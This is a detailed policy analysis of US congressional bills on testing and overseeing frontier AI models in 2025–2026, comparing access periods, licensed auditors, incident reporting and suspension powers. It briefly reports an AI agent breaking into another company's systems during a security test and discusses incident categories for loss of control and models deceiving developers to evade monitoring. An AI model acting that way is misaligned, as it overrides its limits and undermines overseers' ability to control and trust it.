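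The department must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The term roughly means a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape their control. The options include "potential nationalization", but the department would only draft proposals, which Congress could ignore. The bill gives it no power to nationalise the technology, although a second article in Reason claims that it could do so if it judged adverse events probable enough.

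The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. That clause doesn't mention the deployment bar, which would remain law but refer to a programme that no longer existed.

### The Romney bill of 2024

Nine months earlier, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties had introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), or S. 5616. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold, but it requires less access and gives the government more power over a model's release.

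| | Hawley and Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Romney and others, S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Programme in the Energy Department | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Who runs the tests | The department, with outside assessors where feasible | The developer, using an evaluation the office designs |
| Risks | Broad, from loss of control to labour markets | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber only |
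| Deadline for officials | None | 90 days |
| Power to prohibit release | None | Yes, if safeguards are insufficient |
| Fine | At least $1 million a day | At most $1 million a day |
| Prison | None specified | Up to 10 years for knowingly deploying a prohibited model |
| New money | None | $50 million authorised |

FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* describes that bill's evaluation as a "take-home test". The developer would evaluate its own model and submit the results, and the under secretary could then open a review and ask for more material. If the under secretary prohibited the release, the developer would receive an explanation and could seek a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. S. 2938 has none of these procedures, though they are less necessary there because the bill gives no official a decision that a developer could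 appeal.

The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in a summary from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, but the phrase doesn't appear in the bill. Instead, the bill lets a developer that has filed its results deploy unless the under secretary acts. It doesn't expressly stop the developer from releasing the model during the 90-day review, and an early release would defeat the review's purpose if the weights were published. The Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation, which might have closed that gap.

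Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and he left the Senate. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the Hawley and Blumenthal scheme in a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. The U.S. Senate draft *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* has a longer full title whose initials spell TRUMP AMERICA. Its Title VI copies S. 2938 almost word for word, including the threshold, the list of materials, the minimum fine and the seven-year limit, but omits the opening statement of purposes and the separate definition of artificial intelligence.

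The important changes come from the rest of the draft. Most of it takes effect 180 days after enactment, which would give the Department of Energy time to open the programme before developers had to join. Title IX gives CAISI a statutory basis but keeps its testing voluntary and adds no enforcement powers. Developers would therefore face compulsory testing at Energy and voluntary testing at Commerce. Title IX also restricts access to confidential material that companies give CAISI, but Title VI has no similar restriction for the model weights they would have to give Energy.

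Title VII would let people sue developers for harm caused by defective AI products. A plaintiff who obtained the department's report of a bad test result might use it to show that the developer knew about the risk and released the model anyway, although classification could keep the report out of court.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Opponents argue that compulsory testing would slow American companies in a race with China. Reason wrote that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products, and Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted similar White House warnings about innovation. Blumenthal answered that companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public". Hawley said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections come second to AI. Neither answer addresses the harm from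 delay, which a deadline like Romney's would at least have limited.

The Foundation for American Innovation also objects in principle, arguing that the creation of CAISI settled the question in favour of voluntary testing and that Congress should not build an "FDA for AI models". The comparison overstates what S. 2938 would do, since the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. And one commerce secretary's decision about a voluntary body doesn't settle what Congress should require.

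Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, as saying that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and that lawmakers should pair it with reports of harmful events after release. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident but doesn't require anyone to report one. It also doesn't require the department to publish any test results, though Hawley said the bill would leave the American people better informed.

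Blackburn, who sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs a subcommittee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said this might be enough to get the bill considered there, but that industry opposition could still stop it. In July, Modern Action's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill-tracking page, still listed the original referral to the committee as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

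## Senator Warner's two bills: 21 and 45 days of access before release

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote two bills in 2026 that set fixed periods for government access to frontier models before release. The July bill would give the NSA access at least 21 days before release, and the September bill would give a new board in the Commerce Department access at least 45 days before. S. 2938, by contrast, sets no limit on how long the Energy Department may spend testing a model.

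Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) on 21 July as part of a package that also covered data centres, workers and AI agents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists no cosponsors. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* shows its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The text on Warner's website, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is a draft with the bill number left blank. It contains misspellings and faulty cross-references, which suggest that it was written in a hurry.

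### A definition based on capability

The July bill has no threshold for training compute or revenue. It covers any model, or system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. This scope is broader than that of the June executive order, which is based only on cyber capabilities.

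The words "could be modified" matter especially for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain those models. The phrase also makes the definition hard to apply, because a skilled team can improve most models at most tasks and the bill doesn't specify how much effort or money to assume. The bill doesn't define "provider" either, so a cloud company that offers another firm's model might have duties of its own. It is also unclear whether an update to a released model counts as a new model. If it does, each update could require another 21 days of government access.

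### An advisory board inside NIST

An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would decide what counts as "high levels of performance." The secretary of commerce would have 90 days from enactment to set up the board inside NIST. The commerce secretary, the Treasury secretary and the heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would then add outside experts, some employed by AI developers and some independent of them. Members would serve a term of up to three years, renewable once, and would elect their own chair.

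Company experts would bring knowledge that officials lack, but their employers would also gain a voice in deciding which models the law covers. The bill requires members to publicly disclose their financial and employment ties and to stay out of votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". This rule may not stop them from voting on a general definition, since that would affect every developer. Members would also need a Top Secret clearance, which generally rules out non-U.S. citizens.

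The board is advisory. It would design the evaluations that identify dangerous capabilities and publish best practices on model cards (the documents in which developers describe their models), cybersecurity, risks from staff who have access to models, and how much developers should spend on safety research. The bill gives it no power to examine a particular model or to order a developer to do anything.

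The board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting, but the access duty has no separate start date and would apparently apply from enactment. For at least the first few months, developers would have to decide for themselves whether their models were covered. King & Spalding advises them to record how they reached that decision.

### What the NSA would receive

The provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access at least 21 calendar days before introducing the model "into interstate or foreign commerce". It would have to hand over the weights and the software needed to run the model, so the NSA could test it on its own machines. The duty probably doesn't cover a model that a developer only uses internally, because the developer hasn't put it on the market. The White House's voluntary period is at most 30 days, whereas the bill's 21 days is a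 minimum.

The NSA would also have to open a secure test-bed, a closed computing environment, to outsiders. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and the companies that build or maintain their systems could use it to test how an unreleased model might affect those systems. A utility could learn what a model can break into before attackers had it. But some of the companies that maintain such systems, including Microsoft and Google, also compete to build frontier models. The bill doesn't expressly bar them from testing a rival's unreleased model, though the NSA could exclude them in the rules of use.

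Section 3, which contains the access rules, authorises no new money. It directs the NSA to rely as far as practicable on computing resources provided under President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110.

After testing, the NSA director would share "relevant guidance" to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and the developer could ignore it. King & Spalding calls the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The firm also notes that a company would have no set way to dispute the test results and no defined role in a classified review.

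Choosing the NSA creates another difficulty. The agency also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might find a flaw in a widely used model more useful if the developer never fixed it. Federal agencies already use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The July bill would give them 90 days to assess whether that procedure can handle flaws in AI systems. The bill doesn't require the NSA to tell a developer everything it finds.

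### The registry, the fine and the right to cure

NIST would have 90 days from enactment to set up a registry of publicly available frontier models. Providers would have to register a model before release, but could dispute that requirement. They could also attest that they had submitted the model to the test-bed. The attorney general would enforce all of section 3, but the section's only fine is for breaking the access duty, so a developer that gave the NSA access but never registered would not be fined.

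If NIST's director found that a developer had released a model without giving the required access, the director would notify the attorney general, who would have to give the developer seven days to comply before starting a case. The developer could cure the violation by showing that it had withdrawn the model and given the NSA access. Otherwise, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938, again with no maximum.

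The right to cure would let a developer that runs a model on its own servers release it early, sell access until the notice arrived, then withdraw it without paying a penalty. The developer would lose some customers' goodwill but would already have made those sales. A developer that published the weights could not do this because it could not withdraw them.

### Must a developer wait for the NSA's guidance?

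Section 3(e) counts the fine for each day that the model is on the market "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. But section 3 sets no deadline for that guidance, so a developer could give access on time and still have no guidance when it released the model. Suppose the bill is law and the following happens (the dates are invented):

- On 11 August 2027, a developer gives the NSA access to its new model, including the weights.
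- On 1 September, exactly 21 days later, it releases the model.
- On 31 October, 60 days after the release, the NSA shares its guidance.

On one reading, the developer owes no fine. The fine applies to anyone who "violates subsection (c)", which requires only that the provider give access 21 days before release. A court would then use the mention of guidance only to count the days after a violation. This makes sense if the drafters had an uncooperative developer in mind. The NSA can't write guidance on a model it has never seen, so the fine would keep growing until the developer gave access. The right to cure also fits this reading, because it requires withdrawal and access but not guidance. King & Spalding likewise links the fine to a failure to give access and notes that release doesn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests.

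On the other reading, the developer owes at least $6 million, because it sold the model for 60 days without the guidance. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) could support this reading, since it describes a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. Mandatory testing would accomplish little if a developer could release a model that the NSA had barely begun to examine.

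The second reading would turn the bill into a de facto approval rule. A careful developer would hold its model back until the guidance arrived, and the NSA could block a release indefinitely by sending nothing. It would be an odd form of approval, because even guidance full of warnings would satisfy the condition, and the developer of a harmless model might wait forever if the NSA had no "relevant guidance" to give.

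The first reading is much stronger. The second would punish a company for violating a duty it had met, and a senator's press release is weak evidence of what a statute means. Still, a company about to launch its main product might prefer to wait rather than litigate the question.

Even on the first reading, the clause makes the fine depend on how quickly the NSA works. Suppose the developer gives access on 22 August, eleven days late, and still releases the model on 1 September. It has then violated subsection (c), and the fine runs until the guidance arrives on 31 October. If the developer doesn't withdraw the model after the attorney general's notice, it owes at least $6 million. If the NSA had sent its guidance a month earlier, the minimum would have been about half that. Congress could fix this by ending the fine once the NSA has had the model for 21 days, which would reduce the developer's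 minimum fine to $1.1 million.

### The September bill

Warner's second bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey as the other sponsors. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summarises the bill's main provisions but doesn't reproduce its text. The bill had no number at the time. The Roll Call article mentions no penalties, so it is unclear what a developer would pay for refusing access.

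| | July bill (S. 5061) | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives access | The NSA's AI Security Center | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Minimum period before release | 21 days | 45 days |
| Rules for developers | Best practices from the Risk Board | Enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
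| Penalty | At least $100,000 a day for breaking the access duty | Not reported |

The largest change is from advice to binding standards. Under the July bill, a developer could lawfully release a model even if the NSA found it extremely dangerous. A developer would break the law under the September bill by falling short of the board's standards, so what the board learned during the 45 days could have legal consequences. Roll Call's summary leaves open whether the board could stop a release or only act afterwards. Developers would also have to put safety plans in place.

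The move from the NSA to the Commerce Department puts a civilian body in charge. It could probably publish more of its findings, and it would not have the NSA's interest in keeping some flaws secret. But it would initially lack the NSA's classified knowledge of how foreign governments attack computer systems. A board that had to examine every frontier model would also probably need far more money than CAISI, the department's current testing body, receives.

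The access period more than doubles, from 21 days to 45. That would give testers more time, but a developer would have to hold a finished model back from release for over six weeks.

The September bill would also make incident reporting compulsory, with deadlines. Under the July bill, reporting would be voluntary. NIST would create a public database within a year, and companies, researchers and others could report incidents to it. Warner's office compares this with the aviation industry's system. NIST would leave out the names of those affected unless they consented, and would consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. Such protection can encourage honest reports from people who fear blame, but a company could still keep quiet about its worst failures.

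### Warner's case for acting before an incident

Warner worries about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank's systems, a water supply or a hospital. He doesn't base his argument on human extinction, which he called "over the top" in a mid-September interview reported in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He compared AI with cars and aircraft, which nobody would use without some outside safety review. He thought safety protocols were the only measure Congress could realistically pass before January, and suggested British practice as a template. But UK AISI tests models by agreement with developers, so copying it would not make access compulsory.

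Warner called a rival bill well-intentioned, but his main complaint was that much of it dealt with reporting after something had gone wrong. The bill came from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he told Reuters. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also quotes him: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Schatz made the same case to Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, calling for rules before something "horrifying" happens.

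The incident that contributed most to this sense of urgency only partly supports the case for early access. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Requiring developers to show officials a model 21 or 45 days before release wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in, because a developer can run such a test long before it plans a release. The September bill's safety plans and security controls might have helped if they applied to internal use.

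Some Republicans made a case for waiting, telling Reuters that the private sector should first see what it can do, or that voters' demand for guardrails would take a long time to work through. In the Senate, Schatz answered that kind of argument by asking whether companies preparing for record stock-market listings would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. That is a fair reason to doubt voluntary promises, but it doesn't show that a new board would choose the right standards.

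### The blocked request of 29 September

On 29 September, the day the White House released its voluntary accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the September bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Warner described his request as "pared down as possible", but Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

According to Roll Call, Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He was still working on his own bill with Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear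 whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

Cruz's concern about haste was reasonable, because Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator with binding powers through a bill that didn't yet have a number. But Cruz's own committee had had S. 5061 since July and could have held hearings on compulsory access. His concern about concentrated authority applies much more to the September bill than to the July one, whose Risk Board can only advise.

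The failed request is weak evidence of how many senators oppose the bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had blocked a bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, in the same way. Kennedy wanted developers to build an emergency off switch into advanced models. At least one Republican favours compulsory testing. Josh Hawley, the sponsor of S. 2938, argued for it in the Washington Post on the day Cruz objected.

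Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill and that he expected Congress to be away until after the midterms (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI safety between the election and the start of the new Congress. Like S. 2938, both of Warner's bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

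## The FRONTIER Act: licensed auditors and a new under secretary

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private auditors licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, whereas Senator Warner's bills rely on government testers. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, including one that its developer uses only internally, but it would not require any government body to see a model before its release.

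Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from a much broader draft that the pair released in June. The text on Trahan's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a print dated 22 July with the bill number left blank.

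The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. Like Warner's bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Three tiers of developer

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

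| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use |
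| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill covers only a "handful of companies", which is probably right for the top tier.

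The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. In setting them, officials would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. That is a reason to lower the compute threshold, so the rule against lowering it is hard to justify.

### The under secretary and the registry

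The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, without a Senate vote. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to write rules on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. The under secretary would also receive incident reports and run the registry.

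The bill doesn't include CAISI or authorise money for the new office. Registration fees could pay only for the registry. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. That criticism applies more to the July bill, since the June draft did authorise money.

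The registry would list companies rather than models. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement naming the company's main owners and contacts. The bill gives the under secretary no power to reject a truthful and complete statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than licensing. The penalty for developing or operating a model without a current statement would be $10,000 a day.

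### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer would have a year to publish a safety framework and would then have to comply with it. The framework would describe which capabilities the company treats as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, how it protects its weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer would choose its own risk thresholds, subject to the under secretary's minimum requirements. If it later made a significant change, it would have 30 days to publish a justification.

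Every frontier developer would also have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment under the developer's framework. A developer in the lowest tier would not need a framework, so its report might not cover catastrophic risk.

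Every three months, large developers would normally have to send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The government could therefore learn of a dangerous system long before its developer planned to sell it, though officials would depend on the company's own account. None of the bills discussed so far has an equivalent requirement.

### Two kinds of audit

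The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result.

Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO), an auditor licensed by the under secretary. The IVO would assess whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, so following a weak framework would not be enough. The standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

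That standard could be permissive. On a simple expected-value reading, a model with a hypothetical one per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass if its anticipated benefits exceeded $1 billion. The bill doesn't specify how auditors should estimate risks and benefits, or how they should weigh profits against deaths.

The licensed auditor would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to carry out the recommended fixes, and the auditor would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the under secretary would receive the auditor's opinion and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report.

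The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the fixes. The under secretary's rules might do so, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether this phrase refers to developers or auditors.

The start date of the audit requirement is also uncertain. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the under secretary licensing the first one with capacity to take on work. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, that deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses meet the standard. Current testing methods can't guarantee that, so an under secretary who applied the clause literally might never license anyone, in which case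 the requirement would never take effect.

### Who sees a model before release

The bill would give federal officials documents, but not the use of a model or a copy of its weights before release. On request, the under secretary and the attorney general could see a licensed auditor's full report and supporting materials. A developer that released a model under confidentiality for security reasons could delay publishing the transparency report, but would have to send it to the under secretary no later than that release.

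Licensed auditors would have much deeper access. Very large developers would have to give them timely access to unredacted records, staff and "systems", and to any other information they reasonably need. The bill doesn't mention weights here, but this wording probably covers unreleased models, especially because auditors would also have to assess risks from internal use.

The Act does not require the auditor to examine a model before its release, or the developer to wait for an examination. If an auditor reports in January, the developer could finish a new model in March and release it in April, and the next report might not arrive until July. If the auditor concluded in the meantime that new capabilities had invalidated its January findings, it would have seven days to say so. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, but the order would not delay the release.

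### The case for and against private auditors

The best reason to use private auditors is that they could more easily hire skilled staff. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the developers who compete for them pay far more than the government does. A private auditor could charge developers enough to match those salaries, and it could hire quickly. CAISI, by contrast, has little money and has been losing staff. An auditor could also subcontract specialist work, for example to a biosecurity laboratory.

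Licensed auditors would also have the advantage of continuous access. They would work with a company for months, so they could check whether staff follow the security rules and whether managers ignore bad test results. Under Warner's July bill, by contrast, the NSA would learn little about the company behind a model. Brendan Steinhauser, a safety advocate of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Washington Examiner that doing without licensed auditors would be the greater risk.

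The main objection is that the auditor depends on the company it audits, because the developer chooses and pays it. Only a handful of companies are in the top tier, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a large part of its income, and the client would know this. The bill neither requires developers to change auditors periodically nor prevents them from dismissing a strict one.

Applicants for an auditor's license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and follow the under secretary's conflict-of-interest rules. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable one. The under secretary could order a repeat assessment to check an auditor's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the auditing market was competitive and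 independent.

An auditor could also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. This would give auditors a reason to put warnings in writing.

But the ban on payment that depends on results appears only in the clause on yearly compliance audits, so the under secretary would have to extend it to licensed auditors by regulation. The bill also sets no fine for an auditor that lies in a report. It gives licensed auditors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm, but this much immunity removes an important reason for auditors to be careful.

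The safeguards make it hard to hide an unfavorable report but do less to prevent an auditor from writing a lenient one. Having the under secretary assign auditors to developers would address this more directly, and the developers could still pay for the audits.

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Only companies with over $500 million in revenue would have needed licensed auditors, so "entrepreneurs" is a poor description of them, but the risk is real. An auditor might work for two rivals and would see the most valuable information at both.

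The July bill lets developers impose confidentiality requirements and security protocols and redact trade secrets from public reports. It also exempts the auditors' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act. But it no longer lets developers impose "access limitations" on licensed auditors, as the June draft did. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the auditors' reports, apparently in full, and the federal exemption would not apply to requests under state public-records laws. Industry has a good case for an amendment on that point.

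### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

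Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Harm would count as catastrophic only if a single incident involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and the model contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

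The bill doesn't define loss of control, though the term can determine whether a company must report an incident. When an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems during a security test, the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if it amounted to loss of control, but a company could argue that it kept control because it could shut the agent down.

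### The Secretary's power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could order a frontier developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could be narrow, such as blocking one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard. A licensed auditor that found such a risk at a very large developer would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against a developer in any tier.

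The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is not close.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the risk were too urgent. With invented dates, a case might go like this:

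1. On 1 March, the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. It can last up to 45 days, until 15 April.
2. On 2 March, the developer applies for an expedited hearing. It had ten days to do so.
3. By 1 April, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but also chooses the hearing officer.
4. The provisional order now lapses on 8 April, seven days after the decision. On 7 April, the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
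5. The final order lapses on 6 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

At any point, the developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would receive an answer within 14 days. But no court could review the order until 7 April, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court would overturn the final order only if it were unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The suspension would continue during the case unless the court paused it.

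So a developer could lose more than five weeks of sales before it reached a judge. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. A suspension as long as the June directive against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, could end before any court had the power to review it.

The sponsors tried to prevent another improvised suspension. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue immediately over an action that bypassed it. But this limit might not have stopped the June directive, because the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national security concern. Officials could avoid the limit by citing a danger that falls short of the bill's definition of catastrophe.

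An order would also bind companies that knowingly help the developer violate it, and would normally cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. It would have little effect on weights already public.

### Penalties and who can sue

A developer that broke the reporting or auditing rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A court could therefore impose a far smaller sum than under S. 2938, which sets a minimum of $1 million a day.

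The US attorney general would have to sue for the fine, because the under secretary couldn't impose it, and could also seek a court order requiring compliance. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could sue as well, but a federal case over the same violations would pause theirs. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay a state case by filing its own, though the state could resume if the federal case ended without a ruling on the merits.

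Violating a suspension order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. It is the only offence in the bill with a criminal penalty. Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed others to do so, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

### The June draft

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covered subjects such as fraud, education and the workforce, and it protected whistleblowers at AI companies, which H.R. 9925 does not. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee.

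| | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Very large frontier developers only |
| Who licenses auditors | CAISI | The new under secretary |
| New money | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Yes |
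| State laws | Bars laws on model development for three years | Bars laws on three subjects, with no end date |

Under the draft, licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether a company was complying with the law and whether its safety practices were adequate. But the auditing rules would have expired after three years, and developers would have had up to a year to hire an auditor. Few firms would build an expensive auditing business for a market that might last only two years. H.R. 9925 solves that problem by having no expiry date.

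The draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis, again for three years. It would have raised the centre's budget roughly tenfold, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. To attract experts, the centre could have paid them as much as the vice president earns. H.R. 9925 has no such provision, so the under secretary might struggle to hire people who can judge an auditor's methods.

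The draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate one. H.R. 9925 keeps the same formula. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) correctly reported the draft's penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day, while the Washington Examiner gave it as $1 million per violation.

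### Overriding state law

Preemption drew most of the opposition to the June draft, which would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, among its critics. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called tying states' hands "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

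H.R. 9925 has a narrower clause that would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. A California law on summaries of training data, which the June draft would have overridden, would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

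The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after enactment, which would leave existing laws unaffected. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. A court might have to decide what "new" means.

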